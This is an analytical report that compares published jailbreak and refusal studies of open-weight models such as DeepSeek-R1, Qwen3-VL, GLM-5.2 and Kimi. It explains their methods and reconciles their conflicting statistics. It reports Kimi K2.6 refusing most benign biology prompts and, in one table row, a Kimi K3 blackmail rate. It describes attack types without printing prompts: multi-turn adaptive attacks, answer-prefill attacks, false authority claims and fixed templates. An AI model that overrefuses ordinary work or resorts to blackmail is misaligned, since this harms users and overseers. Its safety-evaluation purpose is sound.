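| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
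| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

The average rate rose from 13% to 64%. Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but the largest increase in its results is 8.5-fold.

Part of the increase comes from giving the attacker more chances. If an attacker made ten independent attempts at each request, with Qwen's single-prompt success rate of 12.7%, the best-of-K formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.127)^10, or about 74%. That is 12 points below the 86% Cisco measured. Either the conversations helped the attacker or the 96 aims were easier targets than the 1,024 prompts. We can't tell which, because Cisco used different requests in the two parts.

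Gemma shows the opposite pattern. The same formula gives 81%, but Cisco measured 26%. Chang and colleagues credit Google's emphasis on alignment, but Gemma's single-prompt rate is above the average of the eight models, which would be odd if it were the best protected. Gemma is also by far the smallest, with one billion parameters, and may have been too weak to produce what the attacker wanted. Testing several sizes from the same family, which Cisco recommends as future work, would help settle the question.

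Success rates depended much more on the model than on the strategy. For any one model, the five strategies' success rates differed by at most 16 points, and no strategy worked best on all eight models. Any one of the strategies would have separated the same four models (Mistral, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) from the other four. A tester with only a day could therefore run one or two multi-turn strategies and probably still find the weakest models in a group like this.

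In Cisco's test, GPT-3.5 Turbo was both the attacker and the judge. Chang and colleagues present this as a way to keep the assessment objective, but a judge scoring its own attacks is hardly independent, and they report no error rates for it. In the Spanish team's test of R1, people confirmed most of GPT-3.5's unsafe verdicts, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain a rate of 87%. Cisco also counted leaking a system prompt as a failure, which HarmBench rates don't cover.

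The number of conversations is also unclear. Cisco reports 499 "across all models", but the published rates can't be simple shares of conversations if there were 499 in total or 499 per model. The single-prompt rates all match whole numbers out of 1,024. Without the real counts, nobody can calculate proper confidence intervals for the conversation rates. Llama's and Qwen's rates differ by less than a percentage point, which would not be statistically significant at any plausible sample size.

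The lower single-prompt attack success rates in Cisco's second study may not mean that the newer models are safer, because its two studies used different methods. In January 2025, Cisco reported rates of 100% for DeepSeek-R1 and 96% for Llama 3.1. In November, it reported single-prompt rates of 18% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 17% for Llama 3.3. The January test searched for a jailbreak for every request, while the November single-prompt test made one attempt with a prewritten prompt. The November conversation tests were closer to the January approach, and their success rates were 80% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 87% for Llama 3.3.

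Cisco ran some models through hosted services and others on local machines, but doesn't say which, or whether Qwen3's reasoning mode was on. The study tested Llama 3.3, so its Llama rates don't cover the later Llama 4.

### Good results on plain requests, poor ones under attack

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compared Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL with three closed models. Qwen3-VL also accepts images, but the results below come from text alone. The team first tested the models on five public benchmarks, then disguised each of 100 harmful requests in 30 ways, using published attacks that need only an ordinary user's access.

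| Share of safe results | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 96.67% | 93.33% | 96.67% | 58.33% |
| SORRY-Bench | 92.27% | 87.95% | 92.27% | 60.68% |
| ALERT | 92% | 86% | 90% | 79% |
| Flames (in Chinese) | 79% | 74% | 77% | 65% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 98% | 99% | 45% | 70% |
| Average of the five | 91.59% | 88.06% | 80.19% | 66.60% |
| Requests that withstood all 30 attacks | 6% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
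| Safe answers, all attacks together | 54.26% | 41.17% | 33.42% | 46.39% |

Qwen3-VL averages eight points below Gemini across the five benchmarks. The whole gap comes from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether a model relies on stereotypes, which contains no harmful requests. Without BBQ, Qwen3-VL averages 89.0%, one point behind GPT-5.2 and ahead of Gemini's 85.3%. The ranking therefore depends on whether the concern is misuse or bias, such as when a model screens job applications.

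The BBQ score may be unfair to Qwen. To save money, Ma and colleagues first ran BBQ, ALERT and Flames through another Qwen model and dropped the questions that were easy for it. The remaining questions are likely to be hard for a related model too. The judge for the other four benchmarks, Qwen3Guard, also belongs to the Qwen family, which could have helped Qwen3-VL if the two models classify similar content as safe. The paper also misstates the size of StrongREJECT. It lists 313 prompts and reports testing 331 of them, but the published rates fit neither number and do fit a set of 60.

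Qwen3-VL came last under attack. At least one of the 30 attacks worked on each of the 100 requests. GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 attacks on only six requests. Because Qwen3-VL had no successes, the totals are enough for a paired test, which gives a p-value of 0.03 against GPT-5.2 and 0.125 against Grok. This strict measure, which counts a request as failed if any attack works, hardly separates the models, because nearly every request fails if the attacker can try 30 methods. The average over all the answers is more useful for comparing them, and it puts Qwen3-VL eight points behind Gemini and 21 behind GPT-5.2.

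The attack results call for caution. Ma and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 refused in 80.76% of its answers under attack, but that only 54.26% of its answers were safe. They explain that a model can begin with a refusal and then give harmful content anyway. For GPT-5.2, this would have to be true of about a third of its refusals. All four models show the same pattern, and a simpler explanation would be that the two columns are swapped in the paper.

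The other, larger discrepancy is in the results for GPT-5.2. It withstood every attack on 82% of requests according to the team's project page, *A Safety Report*, but on only 6% according to the paper. Grok's figure is 4% in both. The page also includes ByteDance's Doubao 1.8, a language model that the paper leaves out, so the two probably describe different versions of the study. Neither figure for GPT-5.2 is reliable enough to quote until the team explains the change.

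*aiXamine* (2026) evaluates at least five sizes of the later Qwen3.5 model alongside closed models, using only the text they return.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows an even sharper contrast than Qwen3-VL. In *Security Stress Test*, published on 11 May 2026, FAR.AI sent DeepSeek's own service high-risk requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. V4-Pro refused every direct request, but under three types of attack it failed on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. The old public jailbreak, which needs only an ordinary chat, succeeded every time. The other two attacks, a false claim of authority and a forced opening to the answer, need some control beyond the user's message. Each succeeded on 99.6% of requests.

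A tester who had sent only direct requests would have reported a perfect score. FAR.AI also tested whether jailbreaking makes the model too muddled to be useful, as sceptics often argue. V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks while jailbroken. This doesn't prove that its harmful answers were correct, but it makes them harder to dismiss as useless. FAR.AI's post doesn't give the number of requests or the rule for judging the answers, so another team couldn't repeat the test from it.

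DeepSeek's hosted service was the target throughout, so any filter on it failed as well, and a private copy can be no better protected.

The studies disagree about whether old jailbreaks still work. Ma and colleagues found that fixed texts had limited success against the models they tested, while attacks that adapt over several turns still worked consistently. Cisco's results support the finding about adaptive attacks. But FAR.AI needed only a fixed text written for the previous DeepSeek model. The teams tested different models, and some developers have evidently trained against circulating jailbreaks more thoroughly than others.

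### What RefusalBench's refusal rates measure

*RefusalBench* found some of the most striking differences between open-weight models. Kimi K2.6 refused almost every prompt, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 refused almost none. Unlike the other tests, it asked about protein design. In May 2026, a team at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence gave its 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, to find out which models biologists could use in their research.

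The prompts come in sets of three that describe the same task with a different target. In one set, the researcher wants a protein that binds to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. The benchmark's labels for these are benign, borderline and dual-use. Even the dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose (a protein that binds to a toxin might become a treatment), so answering every prompt isn't necessarily wrong.

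A separate set of 15 prompts, all requests for step-by-step help with an openly harmful aim, tests whether models refuse when they should. In the table, the refusal rates for these 15 prompts come from the paper, and the rates for the main prompts come from the benchmark's *RefusalBench* web page.

| Model | Weights | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | Refused, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
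| Kimi K2.6 | open | 91% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | open | 0% | 7% | 89.3% |
| GLM-5 | open | 0% | 9% | 73.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | open | 6% | 14% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | open | 3% | 9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |

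Kimi refused every harmful prompt, but it also refused nine in ten benign ones (first column), so it seems to have avoided the whole subject. The results in the last column are worrying for R1 and Llama. Llama refused once in 75 attempts at requests that the benchmark includes because any careful model should refuse them. NVIDIA's Nemotron refused most of the harmful requests and none of the benign ones, so an open-weight model can tell the two apart quite well.

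The 75 attempts are five tries at each of 15 prompts, and a model that refuses a prompt once will usually refuse it again. The paper calculates its intervals as if the 75 results were independent, which gives Kimi a range of 95.1% to 100%. If each prompt is counted only once, the lower limit falls to 78%. R1's 11 refusals could come from as few as three prompts.

The web page also ranks models by Youden's J, which measures how well a model separates dangerous requests from safe ones. It describes this as the paper's main metric but calculates it differently. The paper subtracts the refusal rate on benign prompts from the refusal rate on dual-use prompts, and counts a result above 0.6 as good and below 0.2 as poor. The web page uses the refusal rate on the 15 openly harmful prompts in place of the dual-use rate. GLM-5 scores 0.73 on the web page but would score about 0.09 by the paper's method.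 Both methods are valid, but the web page's seems the better guide for testers interested in misuse, because under the paper's method a model scores higher for refusing legitimate research on dangerous targets, which many biologists would call a fault.

All the models received the same system prompt, which asked them to act as a research assistant and answer as completely as possible. The team also tried four other wordings of the system prompt on 36 of the test prompts with five models, two from Anthropic and three from other companies, including R1. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. R1's refusal rate of zero was therefore specific to the system prompt used, and at least one of the other wordings must have made it refuse a good share of the same kind of prompt.

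Kimi's refusal rate may also depend on how the team accessed the model. The team used hosted services and counted any request blocked by a service's filter as a refusal. Agarwal found that many harmless prompts to the later Kimi K3 were refused on Moonshot's service, but very few on a host without a filter. Filtering might also explain some of K2.6's refusals, though a model can also learn in training to avoid biology.

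RefusalBench found no significant difference between American and Asian developers in how often their models refuse benign prompts (p = 0.39). The test compared ten American models with six Asian ones, so it could have missed quite a large difference. Refusal rates among the Asian models ranged from 0% to 91%, so a developer's region would be a poor predictor of how often any one of them refuses.

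### GLM-5.2 and tasks with no stated bad purpose

In August 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI reported on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had released in June. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark with it. SaferAI also put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability on such tasks.

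Refusing nothing seems worse than any of Cisco's results, in which an earlier and smaller GLM was among the better models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published a month before, offers a likely explanation. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with public jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without stating a malicious purpose.

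SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to the second kind. Benchmarks of cyber skill usually give the model a technical problem without mentioning criminal intent. A security engineer would want GLM-5.2 to solve it, and an attacker can present the same problem in the same words. The result therefore shows that GLM-5.2 doesn't obstruct someone who asks for technical help without explaining why. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would help a person who announces a crime, and CAISI's test suggests that it usually wouldn't.

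The Next Web didn't report how many tasks SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, or whether SaferAI used Z.ai's service or ran the weights. The method of access matters less here than in most tests, because if GLM-5.2 refused nothing, no filter was blocking requests either. It matters more for Claude, because RefusalBench traced most of Anthropic's refusals in biology to the service rather than the weights. SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude as Anthropic serves it, which is also the choice an attacker has.

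### A MiniMax model on a level with Claude

The most favourable result for a Chinese open-weight model comes from *What We Learned from Red Teaming the Latest Open Source Generative AI*, an undated post by Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software. The company tested seven models with about 300 prompts each, including harmful, borderline and neutral requests.

| Model | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
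|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2, reasoning on | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT 4.5 | over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 94% | 84% |
| QwQ-32B (Qwen) | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 (version 0905) | 81% | 42% |

Holistic AI concludes that nobody should assume Chinese models are less safe. The five Chinese models ranged from 32% to 100%, which supports that conclusion. Holistic AI has conflicting interests, since it wants companies to feel comfortable using open-weight models but also to buy its software to protect them.

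The claim that MiniMax equals Claude needs more evidence than the post gives. Holistic AI doesn't report how many of the 300 prompts were jailbreaks. If 100 were, a model that resisted all of them could still have a true failure rate of up to 3.6%. More importantly, the post describes no attacks that adapted to the model's replies, and most models still fail against adaptive attacks.

In RefusalBench, a later MiniMax model, M2.7, refused 72% of the openly harmful biology requests, while Claude and GPT-5.5 refused them all. This suggests that MiniMax's parity with Claude may not extend to biology, but it doesn't refute Holistic AI's result, which came from an earlier version and a different subject.

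The neutral prompts also make the middle column hard to interpret, because Holistic AI doesn't publish what share of the prompts were neutral. If half were, DeepSeek's 6% unsafe response rate would mean it failed on 12% of the rest.

Ma and colleagues found no request for which Qwen3-VL resisted all 30 attacks. This differs from the model's 84% mostly because resisting every attack is much harder than resisting one. If a model resists each attack with probability 0.84, and the attacks are independent, it resists all 30 with probability 0.84^30, or about 0.5%. A fair comparison uses the average over single attacks, where Ma's team found 33% of answers safe. The remaining gap of about 50 points probably comes from stronger attacks and a different judge, and perhaps from a different model size.

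### Where testers of the same model agree

Very few of these studies tested exactly the same model. Llama 3.3 70B allows the best comparison, because three teams tested it with unrelated methods. Zhou and colleagues broke it with 82% of their jailbreaks, Cisco broke it in 87% of its multi-turn conversations, and in RefusalBench it refused one harmful biology request in 75. The only low success rate was Cisco's 17% for single prompts, which allowed one attempt and no follow-up. A company that builds on this model can be fairly confident that it needs its own safeguards.

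Several teams have also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI got past its safeguards almost every time. In Ubicloud's study, it failed against 40 of 63 attacks, the worst result of the four models. Ubicloud's attacks succeeded much less often than FAR.AI's, but they also covered subjects such as keeping secrets and staying faithful to sources. Both teams used DeepSeek's own service, so their results apply to the model as DeepSeek hosts it.

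The tests also agree, though more weakly, on how the developers rank. Zhipu AI's GLM models did better than DeepSeek models in Cisco's conversations and on RefusalBench's harmful prompts, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. Each test covered different versions of the models, but three teams with different prompts and judges reached the same order, which is some evidence that Zhipu AI does more safety training than DeepSeek, or does it better.

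The ranking of Qwen and DeepSeek varies much more between tests. Qwen did better than DeepSeek on Cisco's single prompts but worse in Cisco's conversations, and Holistic AI found them nearly equal. The published tests don't show which is safer, so testing both on the intended use would be a better basis for choosing between them.

None of the studies supports a simple division between Chinese and Western models either. The models from Mistral, a French company, and Meta, an American one, had the highest rates in Cisco's conversations, well above the rate for GLM, a Chinese model.

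### Differences of model, configuration and method

Most of the apparent contradictions come from differences in testing methods. The table lists the main contradictions and the explanation for each that best fits what the testers did.

| Results that seem to conflict | Most likely source | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: 100% failure in Cisco's January 2025 test, 18% on single prompts in November | method | the first searched for a jailbreak, the second made one attempt |
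| Qwen3-VL: 84% of jailbreaks resisted for Holistic AI, 0% of requests withstood all attacks for Ma and colleagues | method | one attack at a time against the worst of 30 |
| GLM-5.2: most malicious cyber requests refused for CAISI, no tasks refused for SaferAI | method | openly malicious requests against tasks with no stated purpose |
| DeepSeek-V3.2: 94% safe for Holistic AI, 1.3% of harmful requests refused in *RefusalBench* | method and configuration | neutral prompts in the first, and a system prompt that encouraged answers in the second |
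| Kimi K3: 4% blackmail on one service, at least 22% on another for Agarwal | configuration | host, filter and reasoning setting all changed |
| Old jailbreaks: limited success for Ma and colleagues, complete success on V4-Pro for FAR.AI | model | the two teams tested different models |
| MiniMax: level with Claude for Holistic AI, 28 points behind in RefusalBench | unclear | a later version and a different subject |

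Differences between models are hard to establish from separate studies. Cisco's conversation tests provide the best comparison because all eight models faced the same attacker, aims and judge. GPT-OSS-20b's rate was 40 to 53 percentage points lower than those of the four worst-performing models. That gap is too large for ordinary judging errors to explain, though a tester would still want to know who hosted each model.

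The published results don't show why Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything in RefusalBench but failed against 27 of Ubicloud's 64 attacks. The model could avoid biology and be weak elsewhere. A filter on the hosted service could also have produced the refusals, in which case someone running a private copy would see far fewer of them. A team could check by running the downloaded weights on RefusalBench's 47 benign prompts, with and without the benchmark's system prompt. The refusals came from the service if the private copy answered most of the prompts, but if it refused them, Moonshot had trained the model to avoid the subject and users would see the same behaviour wherever they ran it.

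## Checking the results against the developer's claims

Readers will compare a tester's rate with the developer's published results, and the two often look incompatible. Cisco found a jailbreak for every request it tried on R1, while DeepSeek reports an average safety score of 95.0 out of 100 for R1 in *DeepSeek-R1*. Both figures can be right because the tests differed. Cisco searched for jailbreaks, while DeepSeek averaged scores from six public benchmarks made up mostly of undisguised questions. DeepSeek also counted refusals by its service's filter as safe answers.

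### A procedure for matching the two

It helps to begin by writing out the developer's claim as a full sentence that names the system, the test and the judge. Nobody can check the claim that R1 is about as safe as other leading models. A tester can check the claim that, with DeepSeek's filter on, GPT-4o judged 8.5% of R1's answers to 1,120 plain questions unsafe. The tester then works through five steps:

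1. Match the configuration. Find the developer's figure for the same weights, with the same reasoning setting and the same filter, or none. If the developer tested only its hosted service and the outside team only the downloaded weights, no two figures match.
2. Match the prompts. Two teams that both used HarmBench may have used different parts of it. Check the number of requests, the categories, the language and the share of copyright requests.
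3. Match the attacker. Compare direct requests with direct requests, fixed jailbreaks with fixed jailbreaks, and a search only with another search that had the same number of attempts.
4. Match the judge. Check the definition of a harmful answer, who or what applied it, whether the judge read the reasoning, and how the team scored blocked requests.
5. Ask whether both figures could be true. If the first four steps turn up no difference, and the gap is too wide for chance or judge error, the figures conflict and at least one team has probably made a mistake. If they do turn up a difference, work out which way it would push the rate.

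None of the outside tests of R1 matches one of DeepSeek's on all four points, so the comparison depends mostly on the last step. Reading the developer's tables as well as its summary is useful, because a table may contain a figure much closer to the outside result.

Sometimes the developer has published nothing to compare results with, as with the first outside tests of R1. The tester should then write that the developer gave no figure, and not treat its silence as a claim that the model is safe.

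### DeepSeek's safety report and its filter

DeepSeek eventually published a detailed safety report on R1, as section D.3 of the current version of its paper. The company took some of the scores from Stanford's HELM leaderboard in April 2025, so it finished the report at least ten weeks after releasing R1 on 20 January. Anyone reading the paper today could easily assume that the safety report came out with the model.

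When a keyword in the user's query triggers the service filter, DeepSeek-V3 checks R1's answer against eleven written safety standards. One requires V3 to watch for jailbreaks, and others cover weapons, drugs and cybercrime. The standards also forbid lottery predictions, promises of service upgrades and answers that break local policies, so a withdrawn answer was not necessarily dangerous.

DeepSeek recommends that companies running R1 build a similar filter. They could reuse much of this one, since DeepSeek published the instructions it gives to V3, and V3 is an open-weight model. But DeepSeek described the keyword list without publishing it, so an outside tester can't reproduce the filtered results on a private copy.

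### Where the average of 95.0 comes from

DeepSeek's average safety score for R1 falls from 95.0 with the filter to 85.9 without it. The drop looks modest because of how the company calculated the averages. The second column of the table below is calculated from DeepSeek's scores for the five benchmarks other than HarmBench.

| System | Average of the other five | HarmBench | Average of all six |
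|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.8 | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| o1 | 95.6 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 96.1 | 72.7 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.8 | 83.0 | 95.3 |
| R1 with filter | 96.1 | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| R1 without filter | 96.1 | 35.0 | 85.9 |

The two R1 rows have the same figure in the second column because DeepSeek published only one score for each of those five benchmarks and used it in both averages. It reported the filter's effect only for HarmBench. R1's HarmBench score fell by 54 points, which lowered the six-benchmark average by nine points.

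The systems score about the same on the other five benchmarks. These include SimpleSafetyTests, on which almost every recent model does well, and BBQ, which measures social bias. A tester who wants to compare a misuse result with DeepSeek's figures should use the HarmBench scores rather than the averages.

DeepSeek took four of the five scores from HELM but ran HarmBench itself, replacing the benchmark's judge with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. It did so because it found that relatively small judge models, such as one based on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, gave unreliable results. That was reasonable, given how often HarmBench's own judge erred when people checked it. However, DeepSeek gave no error rates for GPT-4o on HarmBench, so a ten-point gap between its score and one from the original judge wouldn't prove that the two results conflict.

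The company also counted every refusal by a filter as a safe answer, for its own service and for its competitors'. This makes sense for measuring whether users receive harmful text. But it means 54 of the 89 points R1 scored on HarmBench with the filter on came from the filter. The filter stopped about five in six of the answers that would otherwise have counted as unsafe.

### Can copyright explain the low HarmBench score?

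DeepSeek blames R1's HarmBench score on copyright requests, and gives the example of a request for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song, which R1 failed to refuse. It published no breakdown by category to support this. Copyright requests make up only a quarter of HarmBench's text-only test, which limits how much of the score they can explain.

Without the filter, R1 lost 65 of 100 possible points. Even if it failed every copyright request, that would account for only 25 of the lost points. It would have lost the other 40 on the remaining three quarters of the test, a failure rate of 53% (40 ÷ 75) on requests about subjects such as weapons, cybercrime and harassment.

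The copyright explanation fits the results better when the judge reads only R1's final answers. R1 then scored 58.0, and copyright could again account for up to 25 of the 42 points it lost. If copyright accounted for all 25, R1's failure rate on everything else would be 17 ÷ 75, or about 23%. Copyright could also explain the whole 15-point gap between R1's final answers and GPT-4o, but not the 38-point gap when the judge also reads R1's reasoning.

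These limits allow a comparison between DeepSeek's result and outside ones. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 gave harmful answers to 30.0% of direct HarmBench requests. Their 200 requests were probably HarmBench's standard set, which has no copyright requests. DeepSeek's answer-only score implies a failure rate of 23% to 56% on requests unrelated to copyright, depending on how many of the copyright requests R1 failed. The 30.0% figure falls within that range, although the two teams used different judges.

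HELM's HarmBench score for R1 is 0.47 on a scale where 1 is the safest. That is equivalent to 47 out of 100, which lies between DeepSeek's unfiltered scores of 35.0 and 58.0. All three results suggest that R1 often complies with plain harmful requests. If anything, R1 looks slightly less safe in DeepSeek's figures than in the university team's.

### The in-house questions

DeepSeek also wrote its own test, with 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of problem, ranging from terrorism and drug dealing to family ethics. With English translations, the test had 1,120 questions. GPT-4o labeled an answer unsafe if it broke ethical or safety standards, safe if it engaged with the question and warned of the risks, and a rejection if it was an irrelevant refusal or a block by the filter. DeepSeek reports that people agreed with more than 95% of a sample of these labels, but doesn't give the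 sample's size or say whether agreement varied between models.

For a second test, the company collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with the same questions.

| System | Unsafe, plain | Rejected, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
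| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

On plain questions, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers by two thirds. But rejections rose by 21.7 percentage points while unsafe answers fell by only 16.7, so the share of safe and informative answers dropped from 69.2% to 64.2%. The filter apparently withdrew dozens of answers that GPT-4o would have accepted. All these questions touch on risky subjects, so the test doesn't show how often the filter blocks questions on ordinary subjects.

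DeepSeek's commentary doesn't always distinguish the model from the service. It describes R1 as performing exceptionally well on illegal and criminal behaviour. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those questions with the service's filter, which supports the claim, but to 28.9% without it, the highest rate of any system in the comparison. The commentary would have misled a company that downloaded R1, because the downloaded model doesn't include the filter.

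The report also treats refusals in three ways. They count as safe on HarmBench and form a separate class in the in-house test. A further test, with 9,330 questions in 50 languages, gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. The filter raised R1's score on this test from 74.2% to 85.9%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3%. The improvement depends on the generous credit for refusals. If refusals earned nothing, the filter would have lowered R1's score on the original Chinese and English questions, because it reduced the share of safe answers.

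The number 85.9 appears three times in DeepSeek's report with three meanings, and it would be easy to quote the wrong one:

- R1's average safety score on the six public benchmarks without the filter, where higher is better
- the percentage of unsafe answers under jailbreaks without the filter, where lower is better
- R1's safety score across 50 languages *with* the filter, where higher is better

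### DeepSeek's jailbreak results beside the outside ones

The jailbreak test most strongly supports the outsiders' findings. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the disguised questions, while no other system in the test exceeded 36.4%.

Given DeepSeek's result, Cisco didn't need an unusually powerful search to reach 100%. If each attempt has an 85.9% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 99.7% (1 − (1 − 0.859)^3). A tester who made three attempts at each of 50 requests would then have about an 87% chance of breaking all 50. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not fully independent and Cisco used different requests.

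The same comparison shows why both tests need to use the same type of attacker. DeepSeek's fixed templates produced unsafe answers from GPT-4o 30.4% of the time, while Cisco's search jailbroke it on 86% of requests. These figures don't conflict, because a search can keep trying until it finds an attack that works on a particular model. Fixed templates are enough to expose R1's weakness, but they make GPT-4o look much more robust than it is against a determined attacker.

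With the filter on, 4.3% of R1's answers to the disguised questions were unsafe, compared with 8.5% for plain ones. The filter probably catches jailbreaks more easily because they contain more of the listed keywords and V3's instructions explicitly warn about them. Almost all the protection came from the filter rejecting the conversation, which happened 87.3% of the time.

DeepSeek's result is good evidence that its service stopped a large collection of fixed jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that it would stop someone who adapts to the filter, because DeepSeek doesn't report testing such an attack. The result also may not hold for later services. In FAR.AI's 2026 test of V4-Pro, three types of attack worked on DeepSeek's own service at least 98% of the time.

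One outside result remains hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own. The team from Beihang University and 360 found that jailbreaks worked on V3 95% to 100% of the time in many categories, and less often on R1. In DeepSeek's tests, they worked 36.4% of the time on V3 and 85.9% on R1. Experts had refined the Beihang jailbreaks by hand, while DeepSeek paired templates and questions at random, probably producing some poor matches. Those could explain V3's lower rate in DeepSeek's tests, but they should have lowered R1's rate too.

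DeepSeek may also have had GPT-4o judge R1's reasoning together with its answers, which would raise R1's rate and leave V3's unchanged. Neither explanation is certain. A team could settle the question by running both sets of prompts on V3 and R1 from downloaded weights and having the same judge read only the final answers.

| Outside finding | Closest figure from DeepSeek | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
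| Cisco: jailbreaks for all 50 requests to R1 | 85.9% unsafe under fixed jailbreaks, no filter | no, since a search should beat single attempts |
| Marjanović and colleagues: 30.0% harmful on direct HarmBench requests | 42.0% unsafe, no filter, reasoning hidden | no, if copyright accounts for the difference |
| Beihang team: V3 weaker than R1 under jailbreaks | V3 much stronger than R1 | yes, unless the prompts or the judging of reasoning explain it |
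| Murphy and colleagues: fine-tuning removes a distilled R1's refusals | no figure, but a warning that fine-tuning could compromise R1's protections | no |

DeepSeek concludes from these results that the bare model is moderately safe, comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and that the filter raises the service to a superior standard. The comparison with GPT-4o holds for plain questions, where R1 gave 25.2% unsafe answers and GPT-4o 22.0%, and for the 50-language test, where they scored 74.2% and 75.2%. It does not hold under jailbreaks, where R1's rate of unsafe answers was almost three times GPT-4o's. DeepSeek treats its competitors' scores as including whatever filters those companies use, so it is comparing a bare model with a complete service.

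The second half has better support, since the filtered service's 8.5% on plain questions was close to o1's 9.0% and Claude's 10.7%. DeepSeek can fairly claim that its service did about as well as its competitors on the company's own test, but its results for the unfiltered model confirm much of what outsiders reported. The company also warns in the paper that jailbreaks can make R1 produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning makes such plans more workable.

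### Kimi K3.1 Pro: skill and compliance

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026, it said it had made the model worse at cyberattacks by removing cyber-related data from its training. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. The Indian Express noted at the time that nobody had independently verified the results.

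*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a summary of the company's launch post, describes the test in more detail. The model had to write working exploits for recently disclosed vulnerabilities in programs such as the Linux kernel. It received the source code and a short hint, and a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The scores are therefore best-of-3 rates, which aren't comparable with one-shot rates from another exploit test.

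Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but it still did better than K3. Maier welcomes the comparison between the two versions because few developers publish one, but points out that solving 81% of tasks is still high for a model anyone can download. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Colville puts the model's cyber ability only a few points below that of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark.

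The size of the reduction is also uncertain. Neither The Indian Express nor Maier gives the number of tasks. The two percentages fit a test with as few as 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 19 and 17. A difference of two tasks could easily be luck, but the same percentage gap over several hundred tasks almost certainly wouldn't be.

Moonshot published the weights in early November, as promised, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Within days, FAR.AI reported very different numbers. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4% under an attack that controls how its answer begins.

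FAR.AI's results are compatible with Moonshot's claim because the two organizations measured different things. Moonshot measured the model's skill by counting how many exploit tasks it could complete, while FAR.AI measured its compliance, or how often it gave harmful help when asked. A model with no hacking skill could comply with every request but give useless answers, and a very skilled model could refuse every request.

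Moonshot's measures covered only cyber data, whereas FAR.AI also asked about chemical and biological attacks. Removing cyber data gives no reason to expect worse answers about chemistry or biology.

Anyone with the weights can control how an answer begins, so refusals offer little protection against people who run their own copies. What these people can do with the model then depends mainly on its skill, which Moonshot tried to reduce. FAR.AI's result therefore makes it more important to know whether Moonshot did reduce that skill, and by enough to matter.

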